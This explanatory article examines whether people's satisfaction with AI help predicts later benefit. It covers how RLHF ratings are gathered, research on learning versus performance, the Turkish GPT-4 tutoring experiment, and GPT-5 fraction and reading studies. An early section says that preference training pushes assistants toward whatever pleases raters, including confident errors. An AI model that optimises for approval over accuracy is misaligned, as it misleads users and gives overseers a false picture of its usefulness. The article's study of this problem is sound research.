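# When people like AI help that leaves them worse off: satisfaction and later benefit

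## What a satisfaction rating records and what counts as later benefit

Suppose a student spends a term practising mathematics with an AI chat tutor that explains each step as often as she asks. She likes it, and most evenings she gives its replies a thumbs-up. Then she takes an exam without it and gets stuck on the kind of problem she had been finishing easily at home.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use large language models to reply to whatever a person types, now help people with homework, computer code, medical worries and family quarrels. The companies that build them learn what people think of that help largely from satisfaction ratings. A satisfaction rating is a person's own judgement of the help, given during it or just afterwards. Later benefit is how much better or worse off the person is after time has passed than they would have been without the help. The two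 often agree. In the student's case they do not, though it is not obvious that her thumbs-up was a mistake.

### How people rate an assistant

The simplest rating is a thumb or arrow, up or down, beside a reply. Some systems ask for a score from 1 to 5. Others show several replies to the same request and ask which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such comparisons, made on a graded scale, as the most common way to collect preferences for training. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Visitors who can't decide may choose "tie" or "both are bad". According to the paper, the site uses votes rather than scores because it is difficult to get many different users to grade by the same standard. These votes compare only the two replies, so they can't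 show whether a visitor would have done better to work out the answer alone.

Developers use these choices to train an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual steps. A language model writes replies to a request, and people say which of two they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model (most papers say "reward model"), which gives any reply a score. If one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person would pick it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores mean even odds, a one-point gap means about 73 percent, and a two-point gap means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The preference model can then automate people's decisions,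 as Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes it. It scores the assistant's new replies, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that score well, so the assistant learns to produce whatever pleases raters, including errors.

The rater is very often not the person who needed the help. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish end users from data annotators, who label data and rank outputs, and point out that the "human preferences" used in training are the annotators' judgements. For example, an annotator who ranks two drafts of a complaint to a landlord will never send either. Annotators also work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward a confident reply even when it is wrong.

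End users have a stake in the answer, but they usually rate it too early to know how it turned out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, observe that people often give feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced any consequences. They propose adding a delayed rating, in which the person judges the same help again after acting on it. On their own form, people rate how useful, clear, harmless, relevant, accurate and trustworthy the exchange was. A person can judge clarity immediately, but accuracy is harder to judge because someone who could easily check the answer would seldom have needed to ask.

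### Liking, doing better, believing and being better off

A thumbs-up directly records only whether a student likes an AI tutor. It doesn't directly record whether she does her homework better with the tutor open, whether she believes it has taught her a lot, or whether by the summer she is better at mathematics than she would have been without it. These four things are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true without the others.

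She can hardly be wrong about what she liked, so no test will overturn her statement that she enjoyed the evenings. Her perceived benefit, meaning her belief that she has gained something, is an estimate. An exam can show that "it taught me a lot" is inaccurate, and a stopwatch can do the same for "it saved me an hour."

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured separately which plans people preferred and which plans helped them, in an experiment with 126 people and 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. A language model had written two step-by-step plans for each question. People picked the plan they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random. The software recorded their accuracy and speed, which the researchers combined into one measure of helpfulness, correcting for the skill of the people who had used each plan.

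The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one 52 percent of the time in mathematics and about 56 percent of the time in trivia, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 percent. Six preference models did about as badly, at 51 to 60 percent. Averaging over people with different tastes doesn't explain these results, because people rarely did better with the plan they had chosen than with the one they had rejected.

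In one of the mathematics questions, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-pointers in each, and people had to find how many three-pointers she made per game. Most people preferred the familiar plan, which uses season totals and divides at the end. Only 30 percent of those who followed it got the answer on the first attempt, while everyone who followed the game-by-game plan did.

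This experiment is limited as evidence about thumbs-up buttons in two ways. People chose between the plans before using them, so their choices were predictions, and a rating given afterward may well be more informative. The experiment also measured only how well people did while they had the help, not whether they were any better at arithmetic the next day.

*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a survey of university students that is typical of the evidence on perceived benefit. Of the students who answered, 78.9 percent said that AI had improved their academic work overall, 74.7 percent reported better grades on assignments, and 61.4 percent reported better grades in exams. One interviewee attributed the smaller benefit in exams partly to restrictions on using AI in them. The pattern is plausible and the students may be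 right, but the percentages reflect what students believe about their grades rather than the grades themselves.

Whether someone is better off later takes the longest to establish and is the hardest to define. For students and programmers, the usual measure is unaided performance, or how well they do the same kind of task without the AI. This measure suits skills that people will need on their own, but it is less suitable if the AI will always be available. It hardly applies to someone who wanted advice about a marriage, where the outcome is how the marriage, or the person, is doing some weeks later.

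### Why "worse off" needs a control group

A student is worse off with an AI tutor if she does worse than she would have done without it. Suppose she scored 58 in the autumn and 66 in the spring. She has improved, and would say so. But if similar classmates without a tutor went from 58 to 71, the tutor has left her about five marks worse off. She couldn't tell this from her own experience, because she doesn't know how she would have done practising alone. A tutor can also help a student whose marks fall, since the second exam may have been harder and her marks might have fallen further without it.

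A control group shows what would have happened otherwise. Researchers randomly assign its members to go without the help or to receive a different kind. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. Keen students and students in trouble both tend to seek help, and either tendency can create a gap in marks that the tutor didn't cause. The choice of comparison also matters, since students who use a tutor may do better than those who spend the evening not studying but worse than those who use a textbook.

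Research on AI in education has often not measured benefit rigorously. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ChatGPT in education* that the reported gains can't yet be confidently attributed to ChatGPT because control groups are mismatched or unclear. They add that the published averages could as easily be too low as too high. *Color Me Confounded*, a critical analysis of studies comparing ChatGPT with other ways of teaching, found that where ChatGPT came out ahead, the two groups often differed in something besides ChatGPT. *Looking beyond the hype*, TUM's summary of a critical review by Bauer and colleagues, points out that other studies have no control group or rely on what students say they learned.

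### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of psychology experiments on a version of this problem. It distinguishes performance, which a teacher can observe during practice or straight after it, from learning, the relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill that shows after a delay or in a new setting. Either can occur without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze for ten days with no reward and no visible progress. When food appeared at the goal on the eleventh day, they were soon making as few errors as rats that had found food there all along, because they had already learned the layout.

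The reverse case, good performance with little learning, is more relevant to AI help. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment in which people learned to calculate the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. One group practised one type of problem at a time, and the other practised mixed types. The first group solved more problems during practice, but a week later it solved 20 percent of the new problems, while the mixed group solved 63 percent.

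*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) distinguishes retrieval strength, which is how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is tied in with the rest of what the person knows. Performance at any moment depends entirely on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. Bjork and Bjork call the interaction between the two unintuitive, because the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by practising it again. Practice that keeps everything fresh therefore goes smoothly but adds little storage strength. A gap between sessions, or a switch to another topic, makes the material harder to recall, and the effort of recalling it adds more storage strength.

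In 1994 Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them later. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice and taking tests instead of rereading. Producing an answer oneself has a similar effect. Bjork and Bjork argue that learners miss a powerful opportunity to learn when they look up an answer, or are told it, that they could have worked out themselves. An AI assistant that supplies answers on request makes it very easy to miss that opportunity.

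Robert Bjork writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties one could create for learners do no good, and that a useful difficulty stops being useful when the learner lacks the background to overcome it. A tutor that spares a stuck student an hour of staring at the page may therefore have taken away nothing of value.

This literature bears on satisfaction ratings because learners tend to prefer the conditions that serve them worse. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1970s study, commissioned by the British postal service, of how postal workers should learn to type the new postcodes. Workers who spread their practice over more days kept the skill better but were less satisfied with their training, because they felt they were falling behind colleagues who practised for longer each day, as they were at that stage. In another experiment,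 people studied paintings by 12 artists and recognised the styles better when the artists' works were mixed together. Even after the test, most of them said they had learned better from one artist at a time, so time does not always correct such judgements.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that research on AI in education has also blurred the distinction between performance and learning. Their main example is a pooled analysis of 69 studies by Deng and colleagues, which set out to measure "student learning" and reported an average gain in "academic performance" of 0.7 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with AI ahead of about three quarters of those without. But according to the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026), nine of the 51 studies behind the performance figure let students use ChatGPT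 during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly ruled it out. Much of the gain may therefore reflect the quality of ChatGPT's writing.

Help from an AI may not always work like cramming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI immediately and another a week later. The students who had used AI scored higher on the first test and had a smaller advantage on the second.

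### Questions to put to each case

Five questions are worth putting to any study or incident in which people liked the help that an AI gave them.

- What did people like? It may have been the answer, the manner, or simply having less to do.
- Did anyone measure the liking? Researchers sometimes ask for a rating, sometimes ask only whether the help worked, which is perceived benefit, and sometimes infer approval from the fact that people kept using the tool.
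- What did anyone measure later, and was the AI still available? A better essay written with the assistant open is evidence about the essay.
- After how long? Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which people who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than people who had tested themselves on it. After two days the order had reversed, and it was still reversed at a week, so a study that stopped at five minutes would have recommended the wrong method.
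- Against whom? The comparison may be with people who had no help, with people who had help of another kind, or with the same people beforehand, and in that last case the student who went from 58 to 66 counts as a success.

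## Turkish students who practised mathematics with GPT-4

In the autumn of 2023, several hundred students at a large high school in Turkey were in nearly the same position as the invented student who practises all term with an AI tutor and then gets stuck in the exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment there in which some students practised with one of two tutors built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, while a control group practised from books as usual. The students also took an exam without AI and reported what they thought they had gained. The working paper appeared in July 2024, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*.

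### The lessons and the two tools

Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. The teacher began each session by revising a topic the class had already met, such as combinations or the equations of lines, and solving one or more examples on the board. Students then worked alone through four or five practice problems, and finally sat an exam without books, notes or laptops.

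The groups differed only in how they practised. The control group used textbooks and notes and had no devices. The other two groups also received laptops that opened only a chat window, while a teacher and a member of the research staff watched for students visiting other websites. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

For each exam problem, teachers had written a practice problem that used much the same idea. In one eleventh-grade session, the practice included finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who had understood how slopes work in the practice problem could solve the exam problem, but the practice answer itself, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, didn't help.

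The two tools used the same chat window and model and differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions GPT-4 received before the student typed anything. The prompt for GPT Base contained the problem and told the model to act as a tutor, help the student through the solution and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Base behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave students the answer if they asked for it.

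The prompt for GPT Tutor was much longer. For each problem, it included the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on responding to them, all supplied by teachers at the school. It also told the model to ask for the student's own work before helping, start with the smallest possible hint and never give the full solution. For the line problem, a student who had not started would get a question about the slopes of parallel lines. One who thought the slope was 2 would get a warning that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. Students could still check an answer, but if they got it right without help, the tool would ask them to explain it.

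Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor therefore had the right answers and also withheld them from students. This makes it harder to tell which difference mattered.

The school places students in its ordinary classes at random. The researchers assigned each whole class to one of the three groups for all four sessions, within the limits of the timetable and a stock of 52 laptops. They left the honours classes out of the main analysis because the school selects those students. That left 839 students who had completed a background survey: 320 in the control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the work blind, so that teachers' expectations of their own students would not affect the marks.

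### Scores with the tool and without it

The table shows the main results on a scale of 0 to 100. The control group's figures are its average scores, and the figures for each tool are those averages plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice score | Compared with control | Exam score, no AI | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | | 32 | |
| GPT Base | 42 | 48% higher | 27 | 17% lower |
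| GPT Tutor | 65 | 127% higher | 32 | no significant difference |

The percentages are shares of the control group's average score, which was only 32 out of 100, so "17 percent lower" means a loss of about 5 marks. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the control students' marks. The low averages show that the problems were hard, and some came from university entrance exams.

The estimates adjust for each student's previous grades and for the teacher, the marker, the grade level and the session. For GPT Base, the margin of error on the exam loss runs from about 1 mark to about 10. Before the experiment, the researchers had also registered a simpler analysis that compares the groups' average scores. In that analysis the exam loss is 3.5 marks, or about 11 percent of the control average. Other versions add the honours classes, the students who skipped the survey or more information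 about students' families and habits, and their estimates range from 4.1 to 6.9 marks. Chance alone would rarely produce a loss as large as the one in any of these versions, but 17 percent is better read as one estimate among several than as the size of the effect.

GPT Tutor's result is in some ways the more surprising. Its students scored more than twice as high as the control group on the practice problems but did no better in an exam on the same ideas. A teacher who saw only the practice papers would have thought these students were far ahead. The estimated difference in the exam was less than half a mark, with a margin of about 3 marks either way, so a small gain or loss is possible but a large one is unlikely.

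Both tools also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, and GPT Base raised the scores of students with low previous grades the most. In the exam, the gap was as wide as in the control group. The researchers found little evidence that the exam loss fell mainly on students with lower grades, no private tutor or fewer hours of study.

### Why ordinary chat did harm

GPT Base could have hurt students by teaching them wrong methods, which they then used in the exam, or by letting them skip the work that practice is meant to make them do. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the tool as a "crutch". Their evidence comes from the tool's mistakes and the students' messages.

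To measure GPT Base's mistakes, the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 percent of the time, used a wrong method 42 percent of the time, and used a right method but made an arithmetic error 8 percent of the time. It nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others, so the researchers could compare how students did on each kind.

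During practice, students' scores rose and fell with the tool's. The researchers estimate that students with GPT Base scored about 36 marks higher than the control group on problems it always solved, and about 9 marks lower on problems where it always used a wrong method. The tool's arithmetic errors lowered students' scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high-school students know arithmetic well and should catch such errors if they read the solution. The researchers conclude that students were copying.

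If GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students, its users should have done especially badly on exam problems like those where it had used a wrong method in practice. The researchers found no significant sign of this.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Arithmetic errors in practice did go with somewhat lower exam scores, but the link was significant only by a loose standard. After accounting for errors, the remaining loss on problems GPT Base always solved is 3.5 marks, which is no longer clearly different from zero. If the estimates are taken at face value, roughly two thirds of the harm came from something other than wrong answers, and the rest may have come from the errors. That fits the crutch explanation but doesn't rule out some harm from bad teaching.

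The students' messages are more persuasive evidence. Software grouped the first message each student sent about each problem by similarity, and the researchers labelled the groups by hand. In the first session with GPT Base, 38 percent of these messages just repeated the question, 29 percent asked for the answer and 8 percent asked for help. By the fourth session, 26 percent repeated the question, 36 percent asked for the answer and 9 percent asked for help. Since the tool already had the question in its prompt, a student who pasted it in again was in effect asking for a solution.

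Students using GPT Tutor began in a similar way, and 31 percent of their first messages in the first session repeated the question. GPT Tutor responded by asking them to show their work. By the fourth session, the most common first message was an attempted answer, at 24 percent, and another 22 percent were requests for help working out the problem. These students sent more messages per problem than those using GPT Base and spent about two minutes longer in the chat than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes.

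Asking for the answer was also sensible, because practice scores counted towards grades and copying from GPT Base raised them. Students who did this gained marks in the practice but lost marks in the exam twenty or thirty minutes later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that students in ordinary schooling tend to treat these tools as a way to finish homework. If so, a tool that does exactly what students ask will often do the part of the homework that was meant to teach them.

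The logs don't establish that copying caused the loss. The experiment didn't randomly assign students to copy, and those who copied most might have done badly anyway. Only the comparison between groups was randomized, and GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them. A third tool that had the teachers' solutions but was allowed to give them to students would have separated the effects of the solutions and the instruction, but the experiment did not include one.

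### What students believed after the exam

At the end of each exam, before anyone had marked it, the researchers asked students five survey questions. The table gives the questions, two of them partly paraphrased, and the difference between the answers of each tool's students and those of the control group.

| Question | Answers offered | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?" | Five, from "A great deal" to "Nothing at all" | No significant difference (−0.08) | No significant difference (+0.07) |
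| "How well do you think you performed in this quiz?" | Five, from "Excellent" to "Very Poorly" | No significant difference (−0.02) | Higher (+0.13) |
| "How much time did it take you to solve the questions in this quiz?" | Six bands of five minutes | No significant difference | About 1 minute longer |
| How useful the practice had been "in helping you solve the questions in this quiz" | Five, from "Effective" to "Ineffective" | No significant difference (+0.11) | Higher (+0.27) |
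| How much of the quiz time students would "be willing to give up" in return for the AI's help | Six bands of five minutes | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |

The figures in brackets are modest differences in opinion, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.13 would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 55th percentile, and a shift of 0.27 to about the 61st.

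Students who practised with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than control students rated theirs, but the two groups' marks were the same. The GPT Tutor students also thought the practice had helped them more. This is understandable, since with hints they had just solved twice as many problems as they would have with a textbook. They felt they were getting better, but that feeling was a poor guide to how they would do without the hints.

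Students who used GPT Base scored about a sixth lower in the exam but gave no clear sign of knowing they had done worse. This finding needs more caution than the one about GPT Tutor because it rests on the survey failing to detect a difference. The estimate for perceived performance has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the survey could have missed a fall in confidence as large as the rise among GPT Tutor's students. The GPT Base students' answers about how much they had learned were also slightly lower. It is safe to conclude only that any doubts these students had were too small for the survey to detect.

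Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students overestimated how much they had learned.

None of the five questions was about whether students liked the tool, so the experiment has no satisfaction rating. The questions about learning, exam performance and the usefulness of practice measure perceived benefit.

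The question about giving up minutes comes closest to a rating, since it measures how much students valued the help. But it was about help during the exam, and the students were probably right to want that. Both tools had raised practice scores while students could use them, so giving up a few minutes was reasonable. Bastani and colleagues read the answers as a sign that students may overvalue GPT, but a student can be right to want the tool in an exam and still be wrong about what she learned from it.

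The students' opinions were also of some use for choosing between the tools. Students who used GPT Tutor rated their learning, their performance and the value of the practice higher than students who used GPT Base did, and they did better in the exam. Their beliefs were wrong about how the tools compared with the textbook. A developer who had only these two tools and these surveys would probably have picked the less harmful one, but would have had no reason to suspect that students with neither tool had done just as well as those with GPT Tutor and better than those with GPT Base.

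### How far the result reaches

The study covered one subject at a single, atypical school, where about 77 percent of the students had two parents with a college degree and 62 percent had a private tutor. Students with tutors may be harmed less by copying answers, or may have more practice at using help well. The researchers found no significant difference in exam loss between students with and without tutors, but they had a limited number of students to compare.

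Because whole classes were assigned to each group, the experiment also provides less information than if its 839 students had been assigned individually. A noisy afternoon or an unusually good teacher can affect about twenty-five scores at once. The main analysis uses 172 classroom sessions, which at four sessions per class makes 43 classes, or about 14 per group. Bastani and colleagues accounted for this in their margins of error, and the three groups had almost identical grades the year before. Still, with so few classes, differences between them can affect the results, and some groups did differ slightly at the start. For example, 30 percent of students in the GPT Tutor group attended a private training centre, compared with 21 percent in the GPT Base group.

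Some classes didn't run as planned. Laptops arrived late for one session, the software failed in others, and in two cases a teacher didn't realise that the class was supposed to use the tool. The researchers kept these sessions in their assigned groups, which preserves the random assignment, and found nearly the same results when they dropped them. They found no difference between the groups in how often students missed class. Students filled in the background survey at various points in the term, so the tools could have influenced who completed it. When the researchers added the students who hadn't completed it, the exam loss for GPT Base was larger, at 6.9 marks.

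GPT-4 in 2023 got about half of these problems wrong, and newer models are much better at school mathematics. With a better model, students who copied would have done better in practice, and the gap between practice and exam scores would have widened. The exam loss would remain if copying was its main cause, but would shrink if wrong answers caused a good part of it. The experiment can't settle this because it can't fully separate the two explanations.

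GPT Tutor was a fairly simple tool, so its failure to raise exam scores doesn't show that AI tutors can't. Sungu told Dolan that his team had tested one tool with simple instructions, and some later tutors have improved what students can do without help. A better tool would still have to help more than textbook practice, which prepared these students for the exam as well as GPT Tutor did, even though they solved few problems that way.

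Summaries of the study often leave out the second tool, GPT Tutor. FutureEd, a think tank on education policy, writes that high-school students in Turkey who used AI to study mathematics learned less than students who practised without it. That is true of the students who used GPT Base, but not of those who used GPT Tutor. FutureEd also reports on a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which is consistent with the GPT Base result but has not yet been peer reviewed.

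Bastani and colleagues' online record of the study, last revised in April 2026, lists the journal article and no correction to it. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real students or published an independent reanalysis of its data. Christensen and Donohue (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, write that their "replicated experiment" confirmed the results, but they simulated the trial. A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so theirs can show that the findings are coherent but not that they are true of students. In 2024 the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, called for more studies to confirm the findings, and these still seem to be needed.

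The other large gap is that students sat each exam straight after practising and the researchers did not test them again days or weeks later, so the scores provide little evidence about lasting learning. The GPT Base students might have caught up by the following week, after revising from a book. The GPT Tutor students, who spent longer on each problem and proposed more answers of their own, might have remembered more than the control group by then, or they might have forgotten what they practised, including the hints.

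## Answers on demand, followed by the same work without AI

It is unclear from the Turkish experiment how much of the harm came from students copying GPT-4's answers and how much from those answers being wrong. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Wrong answers can't explain their results, because the researchers gave the assistant the correct solution to every fraction problem in advance. In all three experiments, people who had the assistant for a few minutes solved fewer problems after losing it than a control group that never had it.

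### Fractions with GPT-5, then without it

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems online for a flat fee. The problems got harder, from single subtractions such as 5/6 − 1/3 to calculations such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). The researchers randomly gave 191 people a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. It gave the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the last three problems were the test. The other 163 people did all 15 problems without an assistant.

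Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip a problem by pressing a button. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign that the person had stopped trying.

The table shows how people did on the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had GPT-5 | Solved: control | Skipped: had GPT-5 | Skipped: control |
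|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is not trustworthy. The researchers wanted to keep only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the GPT-5 group, because someone who couldn't subtract fractions could still pass by copying GPT-5's answers. The GPT-5 group therefore kept people who were weak at fractions, while similar people were dropped from the control group.

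Liu and colleagues acknowledge the flaw, and it could account for the whole gap. If all the excluded people were included and had solved none of the test problems, both groups would average about 55 percent. That assumption is extreme, but people who fail at least ten of 12 practice problems are unlikely to do well on the hardest ones.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three one-step problems alone, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. This excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7 percent with GPT-5 and 12.9 percent without. The control group also got a sidebar showing the solutions to the three opening problems. It disappeared when the assistant did, so that both groups had something taken away.

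With these changes, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 12. The difference in skipping, 10 percent versus 7, could easily be due to chance. The 6-point gap is the best single figure from the fraction experiments.

The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The researchers again screened people with an opening question, so the 13-point gap doesn't have the first experiment's flaw, but it is imprecise because only 168 people took part. The skipping result is clearer than in the repeated fractions experiment. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

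It is less clear what the people with GPT-5 had lost, since a few minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget how to multiply fractions. Part of the gap is probably missed practice, because the control group had spent those minutes practising and reading corrections, while many people with GPT-5 had done neither. They may also have tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea. A simpler explanation for the skips is that people on a flat fee, who had just lost a convenient tool, saw no reason to bother.

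Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after they lost access to the assistant, so the results don't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

### People who asked for the answer

At the end of the repeated fractions experiment, the researchers asked people who had access to GPT-5 how they had used it. Of these, 61 percent said they had mainly got answers from it. Another 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it, which the chat logs largely confirm.

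The people who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the test problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. The people who asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the problems, compared with 5 percent for those who asked for hints.

People chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose differently may have differed already, so we can't conclude that asking for answers lowered scores by 12 points or that asking for hints did no harm. The 37 people who hardly used GPT-5 solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than the control group. GPT-5 can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more willing to work. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less willing to work from the start. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but three easy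 problems can't distinguish someone who finds fractions simple from someone who will get lost in a three-step calculation.

Experiments that randomly steer people towards one use or another are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish comparison between GPT Base and the tutor that withheld answers. In four of the six, steering learners towards explanations, hints or their own notes raised their later scores without AI by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. It did not raise scores in the other two, one of which gave students written guidance that reduced how often they pasted in whole questions but didn't change their exam scores. Changing how people use an assistant therefore often helps, but a study that only observes a change in use can't establish that people benefited from it.

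### Learning something new with AI

Most adults have learned fractions before, but Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the 52 developers then took a test without AI, and those who had learned with AI scored 17 percent lower. The AI group had also not finished the task significantly faster.

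The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average developer in the AI group below about three quarters of the other group. Because the study had only 52 people, the true difference could be much smaller. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found that developers who handed work over to the AI learned less than those who stayed engaged with it. As in the fractions study, the developers chose their own way of working.

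*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a smaller effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with cheap, expensive or no AI help, then alone again. All three groups improved, with the rate at which they earned rewards rising by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the difference between cheap help and no help is statistically significant only by a lenient test.

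The experiment by Contractor and Reyes suggests the opposite. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont each had up to 35 minutes to learn about a new topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. One randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, without advance notice, they took a longer test and wrote another essay alone.

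On the first test, the control group got 56.3 percent right, and students with access to ChatGPT scored about 7 points higher. A week later, the control group got 50 percent right, and the lead had narrowed to about 4 points. Independent graders, who didn't know which group a student was in, also gave somewhat better marks to the second essays of students who had used ChatGPT. The later test lead and the difference in essay marks both fall just short of statistical significance.

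The first result has a different weakness. Students who had been allowed ChatGPT were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about 20 percent of the gain, although they estimated 40 percent in their March 2026 draft. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller lead found then is a better measure of learning.

Several differences could explain why AI helped these students but left Liu's participants worse off. The students were learning unfamiliar material, so they could learn something from ChatGPT. They knew a test was coming, and correct answers earned them tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes. They also had little reason to rush, because they couldn't leave the room early. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the work, but the students with ChatGPT spent less of that time writing and more of it reading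 and searching.

The students also used the tool differently. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 percent of those who opened ChatGPT as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9 percent as having it do the work. The essays from that 9 percent, perhaps only six students, were rated far above the control group's on the day and slightly below them a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. Learners who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, and the margin of error excludes zero. Many of those experiments tested tools with built-in teaching restrictions, so the average doesn't describe ordinary chatbots. Still, a loss of unaided performance is not the usual finding, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin are not a fair sample of the evidence.

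### Less time on homework

Contractor and Reyes caution that their result doesn't mean widespread use of AI will raise learning, because outside a laboratory students decide how long to work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined what students did with that choice, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which publishes ALEKS.

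The researchers couldn't tell from the records who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires reading and moving a graph on the screen. If students began using AI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to time spent on graph problems.

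Over the next eleven quarters, the relative fall reached 27 percent among college students, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. The researchers found no change in fifth grade. Students might have been working faster only because they had become more efficient, so the researchers looked at a placement test that students take before college mathematics, sometimes under supervision. Only the unsupervised students had sped up on word problems.

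The researchers measured learning with extra questions that the supervised test inserts at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent over the same period. That drop would take a student from 60 percent correct to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85 percent.

The evidence that students used AI on their homework is strong, since it is hard to think of anything else that would make them faster at word problems only when they are unsupervised. The evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from about 6,700 answers, and the estimated fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The homework times and the test answers also come from separate sets of records, so they can't show that the students who finished faster were the same ones who forgot more.

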